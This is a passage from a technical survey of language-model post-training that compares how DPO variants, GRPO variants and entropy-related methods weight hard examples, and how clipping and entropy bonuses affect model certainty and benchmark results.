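MixDPO did best in every column except Arena-Hard with Llama, where it scored 16.6% against DPO's 20.4%. In an ablation with Llama, the final fine-tuning on the hard pairs raised the length-controlled win rate compared with stopping after the easy pairs, so the hard pairs contributed something.

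The method is very sensitive to how many pairs count as hard. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 1.5 sent about half the data to fine-tuning, and Llama's win rate fell from 36.7% to 2.6%, below its score before preference training. The results also depend on how difficulty is measured. When the team used margins from a reward model instead of the original ratings, the length-controlled win rate was 7.1%, lower than with ordinary DPO.

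In its final stage, MixDPO handles hard comparisons by training the model on only the chosen answer, with no signal that the other was worse. When two answers are nearly tied, the chosen one may be a perfectly good example even if the preference between them is close to arbitrary. So MixDPO's result is compatible with giving hard comparisons no weight as comparisons, as long as the developer still trains on the chosen answers.

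The table also contains an independent trial of Selective DPO. Pang and colleagues followed its original set-up and used the difficulty scores that Gao and colleagues had released. Selective DPO greatly raised Llama's raw win rate, but after controlling for answer length, it did slightly worse than DPO on both models. Pang and colleagues used a different judge and were promoting a rival method, but their results suggest that much of the gain from dropping hard pairs may have come from longer answers.

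### Whether the studies pick different pairs

Validation loss, which Gao and colleagues use, and the implicit reward gap, which Qi and colleagues use, rank pairs in opposite order, apart from the averaging over three models. This is because a pair's validation loss is −log p, and p depends only on the implicit reward gap, so a smaller gap means a higher loss. Gao and colleagues drop the half of the pairs with the smallest gaps, while Qi and colleagues keep the tenth with the smallest gaps.

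They could still be choosing different pairs, because they measure the gaps with different models. Gao and colleagues use models trained on the rest of the same data set, while Qi and colleagues use one model trained elsewhere. But the choice of model may not matter much. Qi and colleagues got similar results with models from three families, and *Less is More* (2025) reports a strong correlation between the implicit reward gaps of a 1B and a 3B model. Both teams also used UltraFeedback, so they do seem to disagree about which pairs to keep, although the evidence on each side is modest. One side found gains of about a point over random pairs. The other found larger gains, but Pang and colleagues could not reproduce them when they controlled for length.

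The disagreement with studies that use ratings or a reward model is less direct, because those scores measure how clearly one answer is better, not what the model has learned. *Less is More* calls the correlation between the two kinds of margin "notably weak". Gao and colleagues similarly found that rating margins and reward-model margins overlapped heavily between their easy and hard pairs. Pang and colleagues report a clear positive correlation between rating margin and validation loss. Taken literally, this would mean that pairs with wide margins are harder to learn, which is the opposite of what their measure assumes. They may have plotted one of the two variables in reverse.

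"Hard" can also describe a single answer. *HPS* (2025) proposes a loss for prompts with several rejected answers that concentrates on the hardest one, which is the one the model rewards most. If the chosen answer beats that one by a wide margin, it beats the others too. A developer could use this loss within each prompt and still drop the hardest prompts.

In *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) note that earlier studies had recommended both large reward-model margins and small implicit reward gaps. A pair can have both if one answer is clearly better and the model being trained has not yet learned to prefer it. They therefore score each pair by subtracting the absolute value of the implicit reward gap from the absolute value of the reward model's margin. With both Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, training on the 40% of pairs with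 the highest scores worked better than training on the 40% selected by either measure alone.

The methods in this section treat pairs differently depending on what the model has already learned:

| Method | Model right by a wide margin | Model undecided | Model wrong by a wide margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | little weight | medium weight | most weight |
| FocalPO | little weight | medium weight | most weight, slightly reduced |
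| Selective DPO | keeps | keeps some | drops |
| Smallest reward gaps | drops | keeps if there is room | keeps first |
| Huang and colleagues | usually drops | keeps if one answer is clearly better | usually drops |

The sharpest conflict is in the last column, where either the model or the label may be wrong. Huang and colleagues ignore the signs because of such cases. In one pair, the reward model preferred an incorrect answer by 6.2 points, while the language model preferred the correct one by 5.5. Adding the two would give a score of 11.7, nearly seven times the average, and make the pair look extremely valuable. Subtracting them gives 0.7, below the average of about 1.3, so the pair is unlikely to be selected. Subtracting would also lower the score of a correctly labelled pair on which the model was badly wrong.

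## In reinforcement learning on checkable problems, should hard problems count more or less?

A program can usually check answers to mathematics and programming problems, so bad labels are less of a worry than with preference pairs. A problem is hard here if its success rate p is low, meaning that few of the model's sampled answers pass the check. In reinforcement learning the model learns from its own answers, so on a hard problem it rarely has a correct one to learn from. Researchers disagree about whether to compensate by giving hard problems more weight.

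### One GRPO step

Suppose the model writes eight answers to a problem and the checker marks two of them correct. Correct answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones get 0, so the average reward is 0.25. GRPO subtracts this average from each reward, which gives 0.75 for a correct answer and −0.25 for a wrong one. It then divides by the standard deviation of the eight rewards, which is 0.43. The results, called advantages, are 1.73 and −0.58. The update makes each answer more or less likely in proportion to its advantage.

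The two correct answers have a total advantage of 3.46, and the six wrong ones have a total of −3.46. Dividing 3.46 by eight gives 0.43, the standard deviation again. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that this always happens when rewards are 0 or 1:

update = √(p(1 − p)) × (average push towards the correct answers − average push towards the wrong answers)

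The factor √(p(1 − p)) is the standard deviation of the rewards, and it acts as the problem's weight. (The formula leaves out clipping, GRPO's limit on how far one update can change the model.)

Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right", skips the division, so the advantages in the example are 0.75 and −0.25, and the weight is p(1 − p). *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis, 2026) proposes Linear-R, which divides by p instead. That gives advantages of 3 and −1 and a weight of 1 − p.

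| Method | Weight | p = 0.05 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.95 | Hard problem's weight relative to p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. GRPO | p(1 − p) | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 19% |
| GRPO | √(p(1 − p)) | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 44% |
| Equal weights | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Linear-R | 1 − p | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 190% |

Only the last column is comparable between methods, because a developer can make up for smaller weights overall by raising the learning rate.

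### Too much weight or too little?

According to Bay and Yearick, Dr. GRPO removed the division because it gave very easy and very hard problems too much weight. Dai, Ji and colleagues (2026) argue in *Harder Is Better* that GRPO gives hard problems too little weight. Both descriptions fit the table, where GRPO gives the hard problem 2.3 times the relative weight that Dr. GRPO does, but less than half of what it would get if all problems counted equally.

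The two teams have different ideas of neutral treatment. Under Dr. GRPO, an extra percentage point of success rate counts the same on every problem. A hard problem still gets a small update, because the model produces few correct answers to reinforce and its success rate changes slowly. Dai and colleagues treat equal updates as neutral, so any problem with a smaller update seems neglected to them.

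GRPO's weight also falls towards zero for easy problems, and Liao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *MCPO*, see this as the fault to correct. They argue that problems the model solves more than half the time need more weight, so that it can turn a partly learned skill into a reliable one. Dai and colleagues argue that hard but solvable problems need more weight, because they expose what the model has not mastered. Both reasons sound sensible, and the formula gives no reason to prefer either.

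### Problems that give no signal

If all eight answers to a problem are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage in GRPO is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. If each answer is right with probability p, the chance of this is p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸, which is under 1% at p = 0.5 but 66% at p = 0.05.

Bay and Yearick calculated how often problems would give no signal on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with published results from 64 attempts at each by Llama-3.1-8B. With eight answers per problem, 44% of the problems would give no signal. Groups of eight drawn from the recorded attempts gave almost the same figure, 43%. Even with 64 answers per problem, 17% would give none. The model had failed every attempt on 4.0% of the problems and solved 7.2% every time, and larger groups would be unlikely to help with these.

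DAPO, another popular variant of GRPO, deals with this by sampling extra problems and discarding any whose answers all agree. Every problem left in the batch gives some signal, but this takes more sampling. Filtering also does not make up for the low weight of a problem with p = 0.05, because such a problem gets through the filter only about a third of the time.

These silent groups also shrink the difference between GRPO and Dr. GRPO. Averaged over all possible groups of eight, including silent ones, GRPO gives a problem at p = 0.05 about 25% of the weight of one at p = 0.5, rather than 44%. Dr. GRPO's figure stays at 19%. Bay and Yearick found a similar narrowing on Big-Math in the share of all updates that goes to problems with success rates below 10% or above 90%. That share is 13.9% under Dr. GRPO and 24.7% under GRPO with very large groups, but 14.3% and 17.0% with groups of eight.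 Much of the argument about GRPO's bias therefore concerns group sizes that few developers use.

The remaining difference could still add up over many steps. Bay and Yearick simulated training on 6,000 artificial problems, with starting success rates taken from Big-Math. After 150 steps, the average success rate on the quarter of problems that were hardest at the start was 0.99 under GRPO and 0.88 under Dr. GRPO. But GRPO's steps are at least twice as long as Dr. GRPO's at the same learning rate, which may account for some of its lead. The simulation also gave each problem its own adjustable number, so it left out the way that training a language model on one problem can help it with others.

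### More weight on hard problems

Heckel and colleagues compared several weightings on four tasks. In one, Qwen2.5-3B had to combine given numbers into an equation that reaches a target. The model solved about 2.5% of the test problems at the start. GRPO, equal weights and a method with the same weights as Dr. GRPO all reached about 0.74. Linear-R and two similar rules that give hard problems more weight reached about 0.80. Three runs of Linear-R gave nearly the same result.

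All the methods did about equally well for the first 150 to 200 steps. After that, the models trained with rules that favoured hard problems kept improving, while the others stalled. Many problems still had low success rates at step 220, and Heckel and colleagues think that the models trained with those rules kept learning from these problems after the ones trained with GRPO had nearly stopped.

Favouring hard problems brought a slight gain over GRPO on school word problems, with a Llama model that started at 1.3%. It made no difference on two sets of mathematics problems with models that had already been fine-tuned. On one of these sets, every method finished between 53% and 56%. By step 90 of that run, hardly any problems had a success rate that was low but above zero, so Linear-R had little to emphasise.

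That suggests the share of problems with a low but non-zero success rate may predict the result better than whether the model has been fine-tuned. Heckel and colleagues proposed this explanation after seeing their results. Another team could test it by counting such problems early in training and predicting whether Linear-R will help.

Linear-R also differs from GRPO when all the answers to a problem are wrong. GRPO does nothing, but Linear-R gives each answer an advantage of −1, which makes all of them less likely. Heckel and colleagues sampled 16 answers per problem. At p = 0.05, all 16 are wrong 44% of the time, and those groups supply nearly half of the problem's average weight. When the team removed all-wrong groups from one of the three rules, training became less stable and the final score fell, though it was still better than GRPO's. So part of the gain came from making wrong answers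 less likely, and part apparently came from the extra weight on problems the model sometimes solved.

The team also offers a mathematical argument, but which side it supports depends on whether updates or samples are scarce. They model how a single problem's success rate, p, rises during training and ask which weighting reaches a target soonest for a fixed total weight. If time is measured in updates, the best weighting is GRPO's. If time is measured in sampled answers, hard problems take longer because the model needs about 1/p attempts to find a correct answer. The best weighting is then √(1 − p), which gives a problem at p = 0.05 about 1.4 times the weight of one at p = 0.5.

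Dai and colleagues favoured hard problems in two steps. They first gave all problems equal weight, then multiplied each problem's weight by e^(−p/2), which gives a problem at p = 0.05 about 1.25 times the weight of one at p = 0.5. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH data set and averaged its scores on six benchmarks:

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Dr. GRPO | 37.40 |
| GRPO | 37.61 |
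| Same weights as GRPO, loss averaged differently | 37.71 |
| Equal weights | 38.65 |
| Extra weight on hard problems | 39.79 |

The scores rise with the weight on hard problems, and the full method also beat GRPO by 1.3 to 1.7 points on three other models. But the results for different strengths of the second step are less convincing. Dai and colleagues also tried e^(−p/10), which gives the hardest problem at most 11% more weight than the easiest. The average score was 39.27, so this small difference in weight produced more than half of the second step's gain. Either the model is very sensitive to small changes in weight or much of the gain is chance variation between runs. The comparison did not include a rule that favours easy problems.

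Equal weights helped here, but in the experiment by Heckel and colleagues they did no better than GRPO. The two experiments used different models and tasks, and may also have differed in how they handled groups whose answers all agreed, which Dai and colleagues left out.

The other half of *Harder Is Better* makes the problems harder. OpenAI's o3 model rewrote each one by adding a distracting story, inventing an abstract term or turning a given number into a problem of its own, without changing the final answer. With the total amount of training held equal, the average score was 39.90 with the original problems alone. Adding stories raised it to 40.95, abstract terms to 41.24 and nested problems to 41.53. The three types rank in the same order by difficulty, judged by how often another model solved them. But simply rephrasing the problems raised the score to 40.73, so about half of the gain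 from nested problems may have come from variety.

### Less weight on hard problems

Liao and colleagues kept GRPO's weight for problems with success rates up to 50%, and held it at its maximum of 0.5 for problems above that. They also added a penalty that discourages the model from changing its answers to problems it has just solved in all 16 attempts. With Qwen3-8B-Base, the two changes together raised average first-try accuracy on three mathematics competitions by 3.1 points over DAPO. The penalty alone raised it by 3.0 points and the new weights alone by 0.3. The result supports protecting what a model has already learned, but only weakly supports giving mostly solved problems more weight.

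The evidence that models forget solved problems is also weaker than it looks. Liao and colleagues found that accuracy on problems where all 16 answers were correct fell to about 95% after the next step. But a problem with a true success rate of 95% will produce 16 correct answers out of 16 44% of the time, so average accuracy on problems selected for a perfect score will fall on a retest even if the model has not changed. The fall was smaller with the penalty, which suggests some of it was real.

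Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, tested many reinforcement learning techniques in one software framework, because they thought much of the conflicting advice came from differences in models, data and settings. They trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, in both pretrained-only and aligned versions, on easy, medium and hard sets of 5,000 mathematics problems. They asked, among other things, whether to divide by the standard deviation.

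They found that leaving out the division by the standard deviation made training more stable and effective when rewards were nearly all the same, as on the easy set. They explain that dividing by a small standard deviation makes the update too large. If seven of eight answers are correct, for example, the one wrong answer has an advantage of −2.65 with the division and −0.875 without it. On easy data, most lopsided groups are like this one, with nearly all answers correct. The finding therefore mainly supports giving less weight to nearly solved problems, the reverse of what Liao and colleagues recommend, and is only weak evidence about hard ones.

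The recipe that Liu and colleagues recommend subtracts each problem's average reward but divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch. All problems in the batch share that divisor, so their relative weights are p(1 − p), the same as in Dr. GRPO. The recipe also changes how the loss is averaged over tokens, and it beat GRPO and DAPO on average over six mathematics benchmarks. Dai and colleagues also used six mathematics benchmarks and found Dr. GRPO slightly worse than GRPO. Dr. GRPO changes the averaging of the loss too, so neither comparison isolates the effect of the weights.

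### Two schedules that run in opposite directions

*Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a matched test. It compares GRPO with two other rules, one using the weight √(1 − p) to favour hard problems and one using √p to favour easy ones, both scaled to have the same maximum weight as GRPO. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on MATH, the hard-focused rule did best on AIME 2025, a difficult competition, while the easy-focused rule had slightly better first-try accuracy on the easier MATH and AMC23 tests.

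The hard-focused weight is the one Heckel and colleagues derived for scarce samples, except that Yu and colleagues ignored groups where every answer was wrong. This weight was among the three winning rules on the equation task, where the model started with near-zero accuracy. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, by contrast, already solved 63% of the MATH test on its first try. The difference in results fits the idea that favouring hard problems helps most when the model fails at most of them.

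Yu and colleagues also counted correct answers during training. The count rose fastest at first with the easy-focused rule, but the hard-focused rule did better later. They suggest that easy problems teach basic formatting and reasoning, and that after that only hard problems can raise performance. They therefore designed a schedule that moves from easy problems to hard ones as the average success rate in the batch rises.

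Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) designed the opposite schedule in *Don't Let Gains FADE*. FADE uses the weight p(1 − p)^α and adjusts α so that the weight is largest for problems whose success rate p equals the model's current average. It therefore concentrates on hard problems when the average is low and moves to easier ones as the average rises. The researchers argue that early in training, hard problems are at the limit of what the model can learn, whereas problems still unsolved late in training are probably out of reach or faulty.

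The formulas show how sharply the schedules disagree. The table gives the success rate of the problems that get the most weight.

| Current average success rate | Yu and colleagues | Decugis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 94% | 20% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 6% | 80% |

Both teams report gains. The schedule by Yu and colleagues raised GRPO's first-try accuracy from 76.5% to 78.3% on MATH and from 10.3% to 11.3% on AIME 2025. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, FADE beat Dr. GRPO and the best fixed weightings for every number of attempts. Each method also changes how much right answers count relative to wrong ones, partly to control entropy, so the schedules may not account for all of the gains.

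The gains on MATH may not support starting with easy problems. If the training problems were about as easy for the model as the test problems, its average success rate was already near 63% at the start. The formula would then have given the most weight to problems with a success rate of about 25%, so the schedule would have favoured hard problems from the first step. The case for starting with easy problems rests mainly on the early training curves. Those curves track correct answers to the training problems, and that measure favours a rule that targets problems the model is close to solving.

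### What each weighting maximises

Davis and Recht showed that the weights a method gives to problems determine the goal it maximises. The update for a problem with success rate p is a weight c(p) times the direction that raises p, where c(p) is the value of a small increase in p. For Dr. GRPO, c(p) is 1, so the goal is the average of p. For GRPO, c(p) is 1/√(p(1 − p)), so the goal is the average of 2 arcsin √p, the function with that slope. For Linear-R, c(p) is 1/p, so the goal is the average of log p. Heckel and colleagues note that weights translate into goals this way only when each answer is either right or wrong.

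To see what the goals imply, suppose a developer can either raise a hard problem's success rate from 5% to 15% or raise a medium one's from 50% to 60%:

| Goal | Value of 5% to 15% | Value of 50% to 60% | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average success rate (Dr. GRPO) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1 |
| 2 arcsin √p (GRPO) | 0.34 | 0.20 | 1.7 |
| Log-odds (equal weights) | 1.21 | 0.41 | 3 |
| Log p (Linear-R) | 1.10 | 0.18 | 6 |
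| Solving the problem within eight tries | 0.39 | 0.003 | 120 |

If users will see only one answer, the two improvements are worth the same. If a checker can pick a correct answer out of eight, the medium problem is already almost certain to be solved, so nearly all the value comes from improving the hard one. Equal weights give a rise from 99% to 99.9% the same value as a rise from 50% to 91%, which is odd for a choice that looks neutral.

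Training can help one of these goals while harming another. In experiments by Yu and colleagues, GRPO raised first-try accuracy on MATH from 63.4% to 76.5%, but the share of problems solved within 256 tries fell from 96.3% to 95.0%. On AMC23, that share fell from 100% to 92.5%.

Decugis and colleagues studied this trade-off on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix. The share of problems still unsolved after k tries falls roughly as k^(−b), so a larger b means extra tries help more. Before reinforcement learning, b was 0.39, and ten times as many tries cut the unsolved share by about 59%. Dr. GRPO lowered b to 0.34 and the cut to about 54%. The weight p(1 − p)², which is largest at p = 1/3, kept b at 0.39, and a method with the same goal as Linear-R gave 0.37.

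To explain the change, they plotted each problem's log-odds of success before and after a stretch of training. A slope of 1 means all problems gained equally, and a slope above 1 means easier problems gained more. They calculated a slope of 1.19 from Dr. GRPO's weights and the current success rates, and measured a slope of 1.23. The calculation had no adjustable number to fit to the result, so this match is better evidence for their account than a correct prediction of direction alone would be. Dr. GRPO also produced the largest improvement shared by all problems, so its focus on medium problems had a benefit as well as a drawback.

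However, giving hard problems more weight did not always help when the model had many tries. On LiveCodeBench, the share of problems solved within 100 tries was highest when the weights peaked at success rates between 25% and 40%. Decugis and colleagues attribute this to noise, since the update for a very hard problem depends on only one or two correct answers.

Most of the improvement on a problem may come from training on other problems. First-try success on the problems used in training rose from 44% to 74%, while success on SWE-bench Verified, which the model never saw in training, rose from 44% to 77%. If learning transfers that well, training on medium problems may produce much of the improvement on hard ones, even without giving the hard ones extra weight.

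Differences in goals can't explain the whole dispute. Dr. GRPO's weights are meant to maximise average first-try accuracy, which is what Heckel and colleagues measured, yet they scored about 0.74 on the equation task, while Linear-R scored about 0.80. This is presumably because Dr. GRPO stalled before it had learned the hard problems. A method's goal also doesn't determine how well it works. Training only on correct answers has the same goal as Linear-R, but it did significantly worse on the same task.

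## Should training make a model more certain or less?

Reinforcement learning usually makes a language model more certain. It makes answers that passed a check more likely, so the model tries fewer alternatives. Many researchers add a term to the training objective to slow this down, but in 2025 others reported large gains from speeding it up.

Entropy is the usual measure of certainty. It is the average of −log p over the tokens that could come next, with each token counted in proportion to its probability p. In the earlier example, where a model gives "so" a probability of 50%, "thus" 30% and "hence" 20%, the entropy is

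0.5 × 0.69 + 0.3 × 1.20 + 0.2 × 1.61 = 1.03

If training changes the probabilities to 90%, 6% and 4%, the entropy falls to 0.39. It would be zero if one word were certain. Most tokens in a solution are easy to predict, so the average entropy over whole answers is fairly low. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports about 0.37 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B before training.

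### Rewarding uncertainty or certainty

An entropy bonus adds α × entropy to the training objective, where α is a small positive number such as 0.001. The bonus encourages exploration, because a model that settles early on one way of solving a problem may never try a better one. Entropy minimisation gives the entropy term the opposite sign, which rewards the model for becoming more certain.

*The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) derives the push that an entropy bonus gives to a token's raw score as −p(log p + H), where p is the token's probability and H is the entropy. In the example, the bonus pushes "so" down by 0.17, "thus" up by 0.05 and "hence" up by 0.12. Entropy minimisation reverses all three signs. Neither rule depends on which word leads to a correct answer.

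Entropy minimisation is much older than language models. *The Entropy Enigma* (2024) traces it to Grandvalet and Bengio, who used it in 2004 to improve a simple classifier when outliers had corrupted the data. The paper also describes a failure on a toy problem, where a model lowered its entropy just by making all its raw scores larger. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns and colleagues used a related idea when training a strong model on a weaker model's labels. They added a confidence term that encouraged the strong model to keep its own confident predictions when the labels disagreed with them.

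### Gains from certainty alone

Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, trained models with low entropy as the only reward, using no correct answers. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way did at least as well as it did with GRPO on 60,000 labelled examples. In another version, they left the model unchanged and adjusted its raw scores as it answered. With this method, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model matched or beat GPT-4o on SciCode, a test of scientific programming. They conclude that pretrained models can already reason better than their usual answers suggest, and that making them more certain brings this ability out.

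Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *One-shot Entropy Minimization*, used a single problem, about wind pressure on a sail, and only ten updates. They tested several models on four sets of mathematics problems, one of logic puzzles and one of programming tasks:

| Model | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 29.2 | 51.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.0 | 33.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.3 | 42.9 |
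| SimpleRL-Zoo, already trained with reinforcement learning | 49.3 | 44.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 50.3 | 49.8 |

The first result matches the best reinforcement learning model in the team's comparison, which had trained on 129,000 problems. But the table reports peak scores, and the average mathematics score could differ by a factor of two between runs that differed only in their random seed. The team preferred a sampling temperature of 0.5 partly because its greater variation gave a chance of higher peaks. Although the updates needed no correct answers, the team did need them to choose the training problem, because they picked one that the model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong.

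Leaked test problems could explain such gains in Qwen models. A later version of the work, *One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning*, addresses this by pretraining a 7-billion-parameter model from scratch on data free of test problems. One-problem training still gave substantial gains.

Some of the gain may come from better formatting. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) reports improvements in several model families, with especially large ones in Qwen's mathematics models. These models initially scored at or near zero because they often failed to follow the instructions, so just learning to format answers properly would have raised their scores.

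Lowering a model's entropy also has much the same effect as lowering its sampling temperature. Untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 43.8% on MATH-500 when Jin and colleagues sampled at temperature 1, and 63.2% on the full MATH test when Zhu and colleagues sampled at 0.6. The prompts also differed, so temperature may not explain the whole gap. Still, the gap makes Gao and colleagues' gain on MATH-500, from 53.0% to 78.8%, seem less surprising.

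Training can aim for agreement between a model's answers instead of certainty about each word. The model can then become more certain of the result while keeping several ways of writing the solution. *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (2025) minimises entropy over the meanings of answers, so two differently worded solutions can count as the same. This method raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on mathematics from 33.7% to 51.6% without using correct answers in training.

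Wang's result in *Entropy Maximization Alone Can Improve LLM Reasoning Performance* is the hardest to reconcile with the case for certainty. Wang trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on one problem with only an entropy bonus and no reward for correct answers. After 60 updates, its score on MATH-500 had risen from 39.8% to 63.8%. This 24-point gain is close to the 26 points that Gao and colleagues gained on the same test by minimising entropy.

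Wang was repeating an experiment from an earlier study of reinforcement learning with one example. Gao and colleagues cite that study as a main inspiration for entropy minimisation. They say the study improved reasoning by "simply optimizing the entropy loss", but don't mention that it raised entropy. The two models differ in size, and nobody seems to have tested both directions with the same settings. But if either raising or lowering entropy can add about 25 points, neither gain shows that its direction was right. As with the random rewards described earlier, brief training may bring out behaviour that these Qwen models already had.

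### Running out of entropy

When training does use correct answers, entropy usually falls anyway. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, studied eleven models from four families under three algorithms. In the first 200 updates, about a twelfth of training, entropy fell by 73% and the models made 76% of their eventual gains. They fitted the results with a formula:

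performance = b − a × e^H

where a and b are constants for each model and data set. Performance rises as entropy falls, up to a maximum of b − a when entropy reaches zero. Cui and colleagues want to preserve entropy so that the model does not reach this ceiling too soon. A supporter of entropy minimisation could use the same formula to argue for getting there quickly.

The formula describes runs in which nothing kept entropy from falling, so it can't show whether losing entropy causes the gains. Jin and colleagues tested this by adding an entropy bonus whenever entropy fell below its starting value of 0.37. The model still improved, so it did not need to become more certain overall to get better at mathematics. Its average single-try success rate on AIME 2024 was 34.0%, compared with 31.4% without the bonus, but the difference across five mathematics tests together was only 0.4 points.

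### How clipping affects unlikely tokens

Clipping is a safeguard in GRPO that can also make a model more certain. Training often makes several updates from one batch of the model's answers. Clipping compares each token's current probability with its probability when the model wrote the answers. With the usual 20% limit, training stops pushing up the probability of a token in a correct answer once it has risen by 20%, and stops pushing down the probability of a token in a wrong answer once it has fallen by 20%.

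A token with probability 0.01 can therefore rise only to about 0.012 before the upper limit stops its own push. The limit never affects a token at 0.9, which would have to reach 1.08. Even if the first token rose by the full 20% in every batch, it would need 22 batches to pass 0.5. It would also have to appear in correct answers each time, which is unlikely while its probability is low.

DAPO raises the upper limit to 28% and leaves the lower one at 20%. The unlikely token can now go from 0.01 to 0.0128, and it needs 16 batches instead of 22. This looks like a small change, but Jin and colleagues found that it had a large effect on entropy. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with four updates per batch and several pairs of limits. The scores are averages over five mathematics tests:

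| Largest fall / rise | Final entropy | Score on one try | Solved within 64 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% / 20% | 0.018 | 45.0 | 71.3 |
| 20% / 28% | 0.539 | 44.0 | 73.8 |
| 28% / 20% | 0.016 | 43.9 | 67.8 |
| 12% / 20% | 0.047 | 42.2 | 69.4 |
| No limits | 0.067 | 45.0 | 72.0 |

Raising the upper limit left the model with 30 times as much entropy. The model solved more problems within 64 tries but scored a point lower with one try. Removing both limits changed entropy much less, because the upper limit keeps unlikely tokens from gaining much probability, while the lower limit keeps their probability from falling to near zero.

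*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives these opposite effects mathematically and confirms them in experiments with three random seeds per setting. One experiment used random rewards, which carry no information about which answers are right, so its result supports the view that clipping itself changes entropy.

In Qwen3 models, Liu and colleagues found that the effect of raising the upper clipping limit depended on earlier training. In aligned models, which had already been trained beyond pretraining, a higher limit slowed the fall in entropy and raised accuracy. In pretrained-only models, it barely changed entropy and sometimes lowered accuracy. They explain that clipping affected only about 0.3% of updates in the pretrained-only models, so a higher limit could change very few of them. A higher limit also didn't improve the one-try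 score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, another pretrained-only model, but it greatly raised that model's entropy. The best limit also depended on model size. Accuracy in the aligned 4-billion-parameter model kept improving up to 32%, the highest value tested, while the 8-billion-parameter model did best at 28%.

They also found that clipping with a 20% limit mostly affected connecting words such as "therefore", "if" and "but", which can begin a new line of reasoning, while a 28% limit mostly affected common words such as "is" and "the". This is a reason to care about the small words that Wu, Zhou and colleagues thought a model need not fit closely.

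### Damping unlikely tokens

Yang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* that unlikely tokens already have too much influence. As in fine-tuning, the push on a token before clipping is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the token's probability, so less likely tokens get a larger push. Because all tokens share the model's parameters, a large update for one token can move another's probability in the wrong direction.

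Yang and colleagues checked this by looking at tokens that a training step was supposed to make more likely. Among those with probabilities above 0.75, slightly fewer than half became more likely. One of their remedies, which gives less likely tokens smaller weights, greatly reduced these errors. The other handles unlikely tokens separately from the rest. So DAPO allows the probabilities of unlikely tokens to rise more, while Yang and colleagues reduce the influence of those tokens on the model.

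These two rules are less directly opposed than they sound, because an unlikely token can appear in a correct answer or a wrong one. The effect on entropy depends on both its probability and the direction of the push:

| Token | In a correct answer, pushed up | In a wrong answer, pushed down |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | Entropy falls | Entropy rises |
| Unlikely | Entropy rises | Entropy falls |

DAPO's higher limit mainly affects unlikely tokens in correct answers, which raises entropy. Yang and colleagues' weights shrink updates for unlikely tokens in both correct and incorrect answers, so they could raise or lower entropy. Knowing that a rule targets unlikely tokens is therefore not enough to predict whether the model will become more certain.

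### Restraining tokens that lower entropy

Cui and colleagues target the two cases in which entropy falls. They show that, for a simple optimiser, the change in entropy is roughly minus the learning rate times the covariance between a token's log-probability and its advantage. This covariance is positive when likely tokens tend to have high advantages and unlikely tokens low ones. Their Clip-Cov method ignores updates for a few tokens that contribute strongly to the covariance, while their KL-Cov method penalises changes to the probabilities of such tokens.

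verl's *Recipe* page for the methods, part of the documentation of a training library, reports average gains over GRPO of 2.0 points with a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.4 with a 32-billion-parameter one. On AIME 2024, the larger model gained 15.0 points.

With its published settings, Clip-Cov mostly selects tokens other than the confident, high-reward ones it is often described as restraining. A token's contribution is its log-probability minus the average log-probability, multiplied by its advantage minus the average advantage. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of training an AI agent, lists settings under which Clip-Cov considers only tokens with contributions between 1 and 5 and ignores 0.02% of tokens.

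Suppose two of eight answers are correct, the average advantage is zero, and the average log-probability is −0.37, as the starting entropy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B implies. A token with p = 1 in a correct answer contributes 0.37 × 1.73, or 0.64, which is below the range for clipping. A token with p = 0.01 in a wrong answer contributes −4.24 × −0.58, or about 2.5, which is well within the range. By this arithmetic, Clip-Cov mainly keeps unlikely tokens from becoming even less likely, much as a tighter lower clipping limit would.

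Jin and colleagues' results raise two more doubts about the explanation. During training, they found only a weak correlation between the covariance and the change in entropy, perhaps because the theory assumes a simpler optimiser than Adam. They also tested ignoring the same share of tokens as Clip-Cov, but chosen at random from those with positive advantages. The model scored 44.9 on one try, compared with 45.0 for Clip-Cov. Within 64 tries, it solved 73.1% of the problems, compared with 75.8% for Clip-Cov, so choosing tokens by covariance may help more when the model has many tries.

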